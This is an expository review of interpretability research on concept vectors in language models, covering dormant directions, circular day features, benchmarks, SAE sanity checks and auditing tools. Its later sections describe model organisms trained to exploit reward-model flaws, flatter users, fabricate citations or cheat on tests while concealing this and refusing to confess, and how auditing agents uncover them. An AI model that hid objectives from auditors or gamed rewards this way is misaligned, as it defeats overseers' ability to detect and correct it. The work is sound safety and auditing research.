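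Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further version called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard groups with poor readouts. They report that it reveals intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but present the work as preliminary.

These improvements weaken any conclusion based on a concept's absence from the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no meaningful readouts in the first third of the model and acknowledged that their method might be the reason. The R-lens results suggest that the method was partly responsible.

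### When a swap uses a dormant direction

A successful swap can still give the wrong idea of how the model works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a tiny network. It takes a number x, computes three numbers from it, and combines them into an output:

h = (x, 0, x), and output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The network copies x to the output through h₃. The first number, h₁, varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

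Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and replaces the part of its activation along (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from x = 5. The steps are:

1. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and they differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to the first activation gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5.

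The vector (1, 1, 0) appears to carry x to the output, even though its h₃ component is zero, because the edit uses the variation in h₁ to set h₂ to a value it never normally has. Ablation gives the same false impression. Removing the component of (5, 0, 5) along (1, 1, 0) leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls from 5 to 0.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention in layers 7 and 8 passes on the position of the repeated name, and that the feed-forward part of layer 8 does not contribute significantly. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) both inside this feed-forward part and in the residual stream. DAS trains a direction so that replacing the activation's component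 along it has the desired effect on the answer. In the table, 100% means that the model on average no longer prefers the right name.

| What they replaced | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All activations inside the feed-forward part | −8% | 0.0% |
| Only the direction DAS found there | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
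| The direction DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the relevant later step | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing one direction inside the feed-forward part had a large effect, but replacing everything there, including that direction, didn't, as expected if the direction is dormant. The residual-stream direction passed the test because it kept most of its effect after the part that later steps can't read was removed.

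### The reply from the inventors of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so even a correct vector will usually have a part with no effect. They illustrate this with the direction (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues consider the right one in the tiny network. It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the second part, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction would fail the test.

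However, the 1.8 comes from leaving the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' test replaces everything along that part's direction, which gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The right direction then passes, but so does (1, 1, 0), because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. So the tiny network can't settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that its labels are somewhat arbitrary, since rotating the three numbers can swap the directions' roles.

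The reply has a better case against the GPT-2 experiments. The direction in the feed-forward part changed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a null result. They point out that a model's preference for an answer can fall by a large percentage without changing any of its answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects matter because several parts of a model often contribute to one answer. Both points are reasonable, so papers should report both the change in preference and the share of answers that changed. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only force one particular answer, so researchers should test it on facts they didn't use for training.

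This risk is greater for some vectors than for others. A difference in means can't include a direction along which both groups of texts have the same average. In the tiny network, the difference between inputs of 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), which leaves out the dormant number, h₂. A direction trained for its effect on the output can include a dormant direction. So can a J-lens vector, because it comes from the model's sensitivity to changes, and the tiny network is more sensitive to h₂ than to h₃. The risk is lower in the residual stream than inside a feed-forward part, where at least three quarters of the dimensions in GPT-2 Small have no effect on the output.

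It also helps to check whether the edited activation resembles any that the model produces by itself. In the tiny network, an activation whose second number is 2 would look suspicious.

### Benchmarks for finding the right direction

RAVEL, from 2024, is one of two benchmarks that score methods for finding directions that the model uses. It tests whether an edit can change one attribute of a thing and preserve the others. For example, changing a city's country should change the model's answers about its country but not about its time zone. In the original results on a Llama-2 model, the best method was a version of DAS trained to do both.

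MIB (2025) has one track for finding the parts of a model involved in a task and another for locating where the model represents a particular intermediate step. On the second track, DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than individual activation dimensions. But both benchmarks score directions on whether they have the right effect, and DAS trains directions to have that effect. A high score on new examples is therefore evidence against overfitting, but it doesn't rule out a dormant direction.

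### Driving a task and representing a concept

A direction that the model uses can still be too narrow for its label. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

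They built two kinds of vector from the outputs of attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part. For function vectors, they chose heads by their causal effect. To measure this, they gave the model examples with the relation scrambled, such as "house → cold", inserted each head's average output from unscrambled examples, and checked how much more likely the right answer became. For the second kind, they chose heads whose outputs were similar for prompts that used the same relation, even in different formats. They call these "concept vectors", but "format-invariant vectors" is clearer here.

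The two methods selected almost entirely different heads. Their top tens shared one head in the smaller Llama model and none in the other three models. Function vectors for the same relation were also nearly perpendicular across formats, so different vectors drive antonyms in open and multiple-choice questions.

Steering shows the difference clearly. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms and French translations and ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama-3.1-70B gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most after adding an antonym vector.

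| Source of the vector | Function vector | Format-invariant vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), which begin French words | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions mostly makes the model start a multiple-choice answer. A researcher who tested it only on such questions could find a large causal effect and mistake the vector for an antonym vector.

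The format-invariant vectors did little when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, and inserting their heads' outputs didn't restore the model's performance when the examples were scrambled. They seem to strengthen a relation the model has already detected. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may detect the relation while the other heads apply it, or that they may be a backup the model rarely needs. The method also selected heads that represent all seven relations, so it could have missed heads that both represent a single relation and cause the model to apply it.

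Causal effect alone is therefore a poor definition of a concept. It would favour vectors that mix the concept with the question format, and might exclude vectors that track the concept more consistently. But consistency across formats doesn't show that the model acts on a vector. Someone who finds that ablating a deception vector stops a model from lying in multiple-choice tests should repeat the ablation in open conversation before concluding that the model uses that vector to deceive.

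## Checking whether one direction is enough for the concept

A vector can pass all the tests so far and still capture only a small part of its concept. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

### Days of the week

Suppose a toy model represents day number α, counting from Monday as 0, with the activation

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7), 1),

and texts that mention no day average (0, 0, 0). The third number indicates that the text mentions a day, and the first two place the day on a circle:

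| Day | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The seven points on the circle average to zero, so the difference in means between texts that mention a day and texts that don't is (0, 0, 1). This vector detects days perfectly, and the model may well use it. But every day scores 1 on it, so it can't distinguish one day from another.

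No other single direction puts the days in order. Along the first number, Tuesday ties with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Along the second, Monday comes between Thursday and Friday. Along any direction in the plane of the circle, the scores rise for about half the week and fall for the rest, so days from the two halves get mixed. Each such direction accounts for exactly half the variation among the seven points. Researchers can check for this by averaging the activations for each value of a concept and calculating how much of the variation among these averages lies along one direction.

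In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They excluded any feature that can be rotated and shifted so that it splits into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that never occur together. A circle counts because its two coordinates constrain each other. On a unit circle, for example, when the first is 1, the second must be 0. They grouped similar SAE directions and found circles for days of the week and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

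Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 questions right. They moved its activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else at that layer with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of 49 right, about as many as guessing would, so finding the circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

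### Are the points between days meaningful?

The points between the days on a circle may not represent times of day. Engels and colleagues did find that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

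They also gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance along a direction outside the circle made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Time of day therefore seems to have its own direction, almost at a right angle to the circle.

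When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the circle at a constant speed, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. A concept with continuous values, such as colour, might behave differently, but anyone who fits a curve through a few averages should still test the points in between before using them.

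### MAxBench

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods for representing six concepts with many members (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four models. Its two criteria for a good representation resemble precision and recall. The representation should be exclusive, meaning that it contains only the concept, and complete, meaning that it covers the whole concept. A vector that only ever makes a model write about dogs would be an exclusive but very incomplete representation of animals.

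The representations include single directions, flat regions and curves, so the benchmark compares them by sampling points from each. Most of the flat regions are affine subspaces, which need not pass through zero. A point in one is

p = b + z₁u₁ + … + zₖuₖ,

where b is the average activation for the concept, u₁ to uₖ are directions, and the coefficients z₁ to zₖ are random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero. For a curve, the benchmark picks a random position along it. It then replaces the model's activation h with (1 − α)h + αp, where α sets the strength, and the model answers an ordinary instruction.

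The researchers did this for 30 points and five instructions, which gives 150 answers. A language model gave them the same three ratings as in AxBench, for the concept, the instruction and fluency, each from 0 to 2. A fourth score, for diversity, measures how evenly the answers cover the concept's members and categories. Suppose half of the animals in the answers are dogs and half are eagles. With six categories of animal plus "other", the diversity score is

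log 2 / log 150 + log 2 / log 7 ≈ 0.14 + 0.36 = 0.49.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four ratings, so it would be only 1.14 even if the other three were a perfect 2. The table shows average results for some of the methods, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Representation | Gemma, 1B | Gemma, 27B | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one direction | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
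| ReFT-r1, one direction | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| SAE features | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Differences between members' averages, affine | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Principal components, affine | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Random points around the concept's average | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

Affine subspaces did better than single directions in every model, but prompting had the highest score in every model except the smallest. For days of the week, Appapogu and colleagues also fitted a closed curve through the seven days' averages. For these, the curve was the best method in Gemma-3-27B, scoring 1.93 compared with 1.87 for prompting, but in Llama it scored 1.71, less than the best affine method's 1.81.

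These results are weaker evidence than they seem that concepts need several dimensions. The single directions pass through zero instead of the concept's average, and their coefficients are centred on zero, so about half of the samples point away from the concept. The affine methods lost much of their advantage when they were centred on zero too. In Gemma-3-1B, changing the number of dimensions between 1 and 16 usually made little difference to the affine methods, so a line through the concept's average may be nearly as good as a larger subspace. Being centred on the average is not enough, however, since random points around it did badly in the three larger models.

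Appapogu and colleagues also built representations for a list of unrelated nouns, such as "rain", "door" and "king". In Gemma-3-27B, some of the real concepts scored lower than this list. Either these methods don't suit those concepts or they failed to find the right shape for them.

### Comparing vectors with mathematical definitions

Mathematics has exact definitions, so researchers can check whether concept vectors reflect the relations between mathematical concepts, whereas nobody has a complete account of what a good representation of animals or emotions should contain. Gangloff (2026) did this check with 201 mathematical concepts in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*.

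For example, a ring is a set of objects, such as the whole numbers, that one can add, subtract and multiply. A field, such as the fractions, is a ring in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter and one can also divide by anything except zero. Every field is a ring, but some rings, such as the whole numbers, are not fields.

Gangloff's inclusion graph records such facts with arrows from each structure to the next, more general ones. One path leads from "field" through "division ring" to "ring", and no path leads back. The distance between two structures is the number of arrows on the shortest route between them, ignoring which way the arrows point, so "field" and "ring" are two steps apart.

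Llama-3.1-8B wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. Gangloff averaged four other models' activations at the last token of these texts and subtracted the average over all concepts. To compare two concepts, Gangloff calculated a ratio:

r(field → ring) = (average score of field texts on the ring vector) / (average score of ring texts on the ring vector).

The ratio fell steadily with distance, from 0.72–0.85 between a structure and the next more general one to 0.52–0.59 at two steps and, in one model, 0.26 at five steps. The vectors therefore reflect how close two concepts are.

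They did not clearly reflect which concept includes the other. A text about fields is also about rings, but a text about rings usually isn't about fields, so r(field → ring) should be larger than r(ring → field). This held for only 54–59% of 520 such pairs, not significantly more than half. Part of this failure comes from the way the test compares vectors. Apart from a correction for sampling noise,

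r(field → ring) = v(field)·v(ring) / |v(ring)|², and
r(ring → field) = v(field)·v(ring) / |v(field)|².

The numerators are identical, so the test only checks whether the more specific concept has the longer vector.

A second test, which doesn't have this limitation, compares pairs in which one structure includes the other against unrelated pairs at the same distance. The pairs with inclusion had the higher ratio in 49–55% of comparisons, again not significantly different from half. The confidence intervals are wide (43–66% for one model), so a moderate effect is still possible.

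Vectors built only from the words in the texts showed the same decline with distance. After Gangloff removed the part of the ratios that these word statistics explained, the remainder no longer fell with distance. The word statistics also separated each concept's texts from the others better, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.72–0.79 for concept vectors taken from the last token. But averaging activations over all tokens, which is closer to the emotion recipe, raised the concept vectors' AUROC to 0.95–0.97, so tests that use only the last token may understate what concept vectors can reflect.

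The vectors also didn't combine the way definitions do. A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse, and a division ring is a ring in which every nonzero element has one. If adding inverses always moved the vector in the same direction, the differences "group − monoid" and "division ring − ring" would be similar, like the word-vector offsets in "king − man + woman". But differences corresponding to the same added requirement had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03–0.06.

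### What the model represents and the vectors miss

The models may represent these relations even though the vectors don't show them. To find out, Gangloff tested whether models recognize which objects belong to which structure. For example, the integers under addition are an abelian group, meaning a group in which order doesn't matter. The rearrangements of three objects form a group called S₃, which isn't abelian because swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from making the swaps in the opposite order.

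Gangloff trained a linear probe to predict whether statements such as "S₃ is an abelian group" were true, and tested it on structures that it hadn't seen in training. In the hardest cases, the object belongs only to the more general structure, as S₃ is a group but not an abelian one. On these, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.85 in a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 in one with 32 billion, while a probe that used only word counts scored 0.20. The models therefore represent more than how close two concepts are. The probe tests whether an object belongs to a structure, not whether one structure includes another, but both relations are asymmetric, and the probe has to distinguish a structure from the more general one that includes it.

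The concept vectors measure what a text is about, not whether the property applies. They scored between 0.44 and 0.67 at separating objects that belong to a structure from those that don't. Texts about S₃, the standard example of a group in which order matters, scored higher on the "abelian group" vector than texts about the whole numbers, probably because they discuss order a lot. "The whole numbers are not a field" scored about the same as "the whole numbers are a field".

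Gangloff then computed the vector differently, using questions such as "Is S₃ an abelian group?" and taking the activation at the end of the object's name, before the name of the structure appears. The new vector is the average activation for objects that belong to the structure minus the average for those that don't. On objects left out of these averages, its AUROC was 0.82–0.89 for the questions and 0.73–0.89 for texts about the objects.

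This is a large improvement, but the two vectors measure different things. The new one is built from labels for which objects belong to the structure, while the original is built from labels for what each text is about. The texts, the token and the comparison group also changed, so the results don't show which change caused the improvement. The new vector still missed fine distinctions. It was tested on texts about six pairs of objects, such as S₃ and the whole numbers, where only one object in each pair belongs to the structure, and it ranked at most two of the six pairs correctly.

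### Steering in a narrow range

Gangloff also steered texts about one structure, such as a field, with the vector for a more general one. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this moved the readout in the intended direction only at strengths from about 0.15 to 0.55. Weaker steering had no clear effect, and stronger steering made the text incoherent. The range was narrower in the 7-billion-parameter model.

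Even within this range, the text changed little. In the smaller model, adding the vector raised the frequency of the general structure's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words. On prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", the name hardly ever appeared.

To test whether the judge model could detect a real change, Gangloff added a sentence about the concept, without naming it, to unsteered answers to such prompts. This raised the readout by 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge often detected the change. Steering raised the readout by 0.21, but the judge found no difference between the steered and unsteered answers in 95–98% of comparisons. A higher readout after steering is therefore poor evidence that the text contains more of the concept.

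### How far apart are reading and writing vectors?

The emotion vectors, by contrast, changed Claude's behaviour at a strength of 0.05. The comparison is rough because the models and the measured effects were different. To investigate the difference, Gangloff built vectors for 48 emotions and compared both groups with writing vectors. A concept's writing vector is the direction that most raises the score of the concept's name, calculated with the Jacobian lens. The ordinary concept vector is called the reading vector.

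| | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine of unrelated directions | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Reading and writing vectors, emotions (average) | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Reading and writing vectors, mathematics (median) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rank of the name after adding the reading vector, emotions | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| The same rank, technical mathematical terms | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

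The last two rows rank all tokens by how much the reading vector raises their probability. Even for emotions, the reading and writing vectors are nearly at right angles, since a cosine of 0.09 is an angle of about 85 degrees. To push the model toward the name equally hard, the reading vector has to be about 11 times as long as the writing vector at a cosine of 0.09, but 100 times as long at a cosine of 0.01, and a vector that long would ruin the text.

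Gangloff suggests that emotional texts differ in tone, which affects most of the words likely to come next, while the next word in a mathematical text is often a connecting word like "therefore". This explanation is untested. The comparison is also less reliable for mathematics because only 15 of the 136 mathematical names are single tokens. For the others, the writing vector is the one for the name's first token.

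A writing vector for a name also differs somewhat from a writing vector for the concept. When Gangloff removed the name's vector while a model was reasoning about a problem, the model wrote the name much less often but still expressed the concept in other words. A reading vector could therefore make a model use a concept without making it write the name, though the judge's ratings show little evidence of this for mathematics.

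Other studies also find large gaps between detection and steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), two directions each separated fake from real examples almost perfectly, although their cosine with each other was only 0.11. Their cosines with the direction used for intervention were 0.12 and −0.06. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored SAE features on how well they capture patterns in the input and how clearly they affect the output. Few features scored high on both, and discarding those with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for detection and steering differed even when the texts matched, so the use of different texts for the two tasks is not the only reason for the gap.

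### Concepts without exact definitions

The mathematical results probably don't apply fully to emotions. Gangloff notes that a text about anger is usually also angry, so a vector that detects the topic will often detect the emotion too. The emotion vectors also responded when only the dose of Tylenol changed, which is hard to explain by word statistics.

Deception is more like mathematics in this respect. An honest summary of a phishing email is about deception but isn't deceptive, just as a text about S₃ can be about order even though S₃ isn't abelian. It also matters who deceives whom. A vector made by averaging over whole texts could give the same score to a text in which Anna deceives Ben and one in which Ben deceives Anna.

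Gangloff suggests choosing texts and tokens based on what the concept applies to, such as the whole text for an emotion or an object's name for a property of that object. For deception, a researcher could write pairs of stories that differ only in who deceives whom, and record the activations where each person is mentioned later in the story. If a character's score doesn't change when she goes from deceiver to victim, the vector may detect that a story involves deception, but it can't be used to tell who the deceiver is.

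## Testing on models whose contents are known

The tests so far would be easier to interpret if researchers knew what the model represents. Mathematical concepts have exact definitions to compare vectors with, but a model may have learned something other than the definition. Researchers have therefore made artificial activations, small networks and whole language models with known contents. The cases whose contents they know most exactly are the least like the models people use.

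### Artificial activations with planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on activations that they generated without a model. They picked 3,200 random directions of length 1 in a space of 100 dimensions, f₁ to f₃₂₀₀, to play the part of concepts. Each artificial activation is a sum of a few of them:

x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀.

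Here bᵢ is 1 when feature i is present and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is a random strength, usually near 1. About 20 features are present at a time. The researchers trained four types of SAE on these activations and set each one to learn the correct number of features. They then compared each planted feature with the closest direction the SAE had learned.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE recovered almost none of them. One of the three, BatchTopK, learned directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. These SAEs still reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because TopK sets a hard limit on how many directions can be active for each activation, while the others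 have looser limits.

In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types 7–9%, almost all of them common ones, although the SAEs reproduced 71% of the variation. This is possible because the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all feature occurrences. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations well while missing most of the concepts, including rare ones that a safety researcher might care about.

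Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared them with SAEs that were partly random. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder at its random starting values. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their starting values at 0.8 or higher.

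| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute and preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Like the good scores of SAEs trained on random networks, this result shows that the usual measures can't establish that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. But the soft-frozen version may still have learned a lot. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting value and also a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, compared with about 0.02 for an unrelated direction.

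The artificial activations may also be harder to separate into features than real ones. They have 20 features in 100 dimensions, whereas the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B used 80 to 320 active directions for activations with 2,304 dimensions.

Recovering a planted feature is much easier with labels, because the other 20 or so features in each activation act as noise that averages out. With n examples that have the feature and n that don't, the squared cosine between the difference in means and the true direction is about n / (n + k), as in the formula for split-half agreement. Here k is only 40 to 50, so fewer than 100 examples of each kind would be enough to reach a cosine of 0.8.

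However, this calculation assumes that the features occur independently. Suppose a second, equally strong feature appears in exactly the same examples as the first. The difference in means then points halfway between the two features' directions and has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, however many examples the researcher uses. Planted features are a good test of whether a method can separate overlapping directions, but they test for confounds only if the researcher plants those too.

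### Small transformers that run a known program

Researchers can also build a transformer that carries out a known calculation. Tracr, a tool from 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a small transformer. For example, the program might calculate what share of the letters so far are "x". The researcher knows where the network stores this share, and can check whether a probe finds it and whether changing it changes the output as expected.

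Tracr's networks look quite unlike trained ones because each variable has its own dimensions, so the variables don't overlap. InterpBench, from 2024, is more realistic. Its small transformers learn their weights through training, which also pushes them to respond to changes in their internal values as the known program would. They are useful for testing whether a method can distinguish a direction the network uses from a dormant one. But the programs do things like counting and sorting, and nobody knows how to write a program for desperation or deception.

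### Language models with built-in concepts

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a full language model, Steerling-8B, with labelled concepts built in. They extracted tags from millions of documents and merged them into a list of over 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label passages with these concepts and used it on more than 1 trillion tokens of text.

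Steerling-8B has a concept module just before the step that scores the tokens in the vocabulary. Each concept has its own direction in this module, and a token's score is the exact sum of contributions from the concepts and from a remainder that carries everything else. Suppose "eviction" has a score of 5, with 3 from the concept "housing", 1.5 from "hardship" and 0.5 from the remainder. Switching off "housing" at this step would lower the score to 2.

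The concept module seems to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. Because this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training, Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module caused a small loss in efficiency that didn't grow with scale. The larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied on them more, relative to the remainder.

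A researcher could test a recipe on such a model, for example by computing a difference in means for "housing" and comparing it with the built-in direction. But the ground truth is less certain than with planted features. The built-in concept is whatever the annotator labels as "housing", and the remainder may also carry information about housing. The module comes at the end of the model, so earlier layers could represent the concept differently. Success on Steerling-8B would also be weak evidence about ordinary models, because their training doesn't force each labelled concept to have a direction.

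### A model with a hidden objective

Model organisms are ordinary language models that researchers have trained further to have a known hidden behaviour. In 2025, Marks and others at Anthropic trained one to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

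To make one version of this organism, the researchers first trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences without revealing why. To win, an auditor has to discover the single motive behind these odd habits, not just the habits themselves.

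The human audit doesn't show how much any single tool contributed. In later audits by AI agents, an SAE helped only if its training data included the documents about the fictional study. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search the training data. Such a search is less useful if nobody knows what to look for or if the model's bad behaviour doesn't come from particular documents.

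### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test of 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, making up citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour to some models with chats that demonstrate it and to others with 40,000 documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method showed models how to answer without revealing the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalized answers that revealed it.

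An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools. The table shows average success rates for the tools with published overall figures.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 35.5% |
| An honesty steering vector | 22.3% |
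| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Every row also includes ordinary questions. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In text completion, it continues a text without the chat format. The helper model writes many varied prompts for these methods and collects the results. None of the three best tools uses the model's activations.

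The five other tools are SAEs, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two steering vectors. For models taught with documents and given the milder training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models taught with chats and given the same milder training, they changed the rate by only about one percentage point. For models given the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Averaged over all four groups, they were no better than simply questioning the model.

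The honesty vector, a difference in means between honest and dishonest answers, is the main reason for this poor average. The other four tools together were about three points better than questioning. When the researchers added the honesty vector, models often confessed to misbehaviour they had not learned, and the agent wasted time on false leads. A researcher who checked only whether the vector made models confess more could have concluded that it made them more truthful.

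Activation tools did help in some cases. For one model that argues against specific AI regulations, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with questions alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with the activation oracle. However, prefilling and text completion with a helper model each worked in 15 attempts.

A low success rate can also come from the agent rather than the tool. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might use the same evidence better, so these results are stronger evidence of how useful the tools were to Haiku 4.5 than of what the vectors represent.

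*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a different way to question a model, using a small addition to its weights that is trained to make the model report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. On AuditBench, agents with this tool outperformed agents with any of the earlier tools.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's list of numbers with text. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short description. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training minimizes the average of

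|h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))|².

Their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) reproduced 60–80% of the variation in activations. The planted-feature results show that good reconstruction isn't enough, so the researchers also tested an NLA on the Haiku 3.5 version of the hidden-objective model. They trained the NLA and an SAE on ordinary text that didn't include the documents about the fictional study.

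In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditing agent without access to the model's training data found the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts when it used a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA described this as an example of "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

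This is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed more than 80% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the earlier grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which may favour the NLA over questioning. They chose the NLA's layer because earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An NLA from a later layer mentioned individual habits but never reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

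NLAs also generate made-up details. Researchers can catch false claims about the original text by checking the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's thinking in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true.

An NLA can also produce a concept vector without a collection of example texts. The researcher edits a description and subtracts one reconstruction from the other:

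v = reconstructor(edited description) − reconstructor(original description).

In one test, the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and added the resulting vector at a single token. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so the vector probably affected how the model interpreted the reward. But Opus's behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate with the public version of the model.

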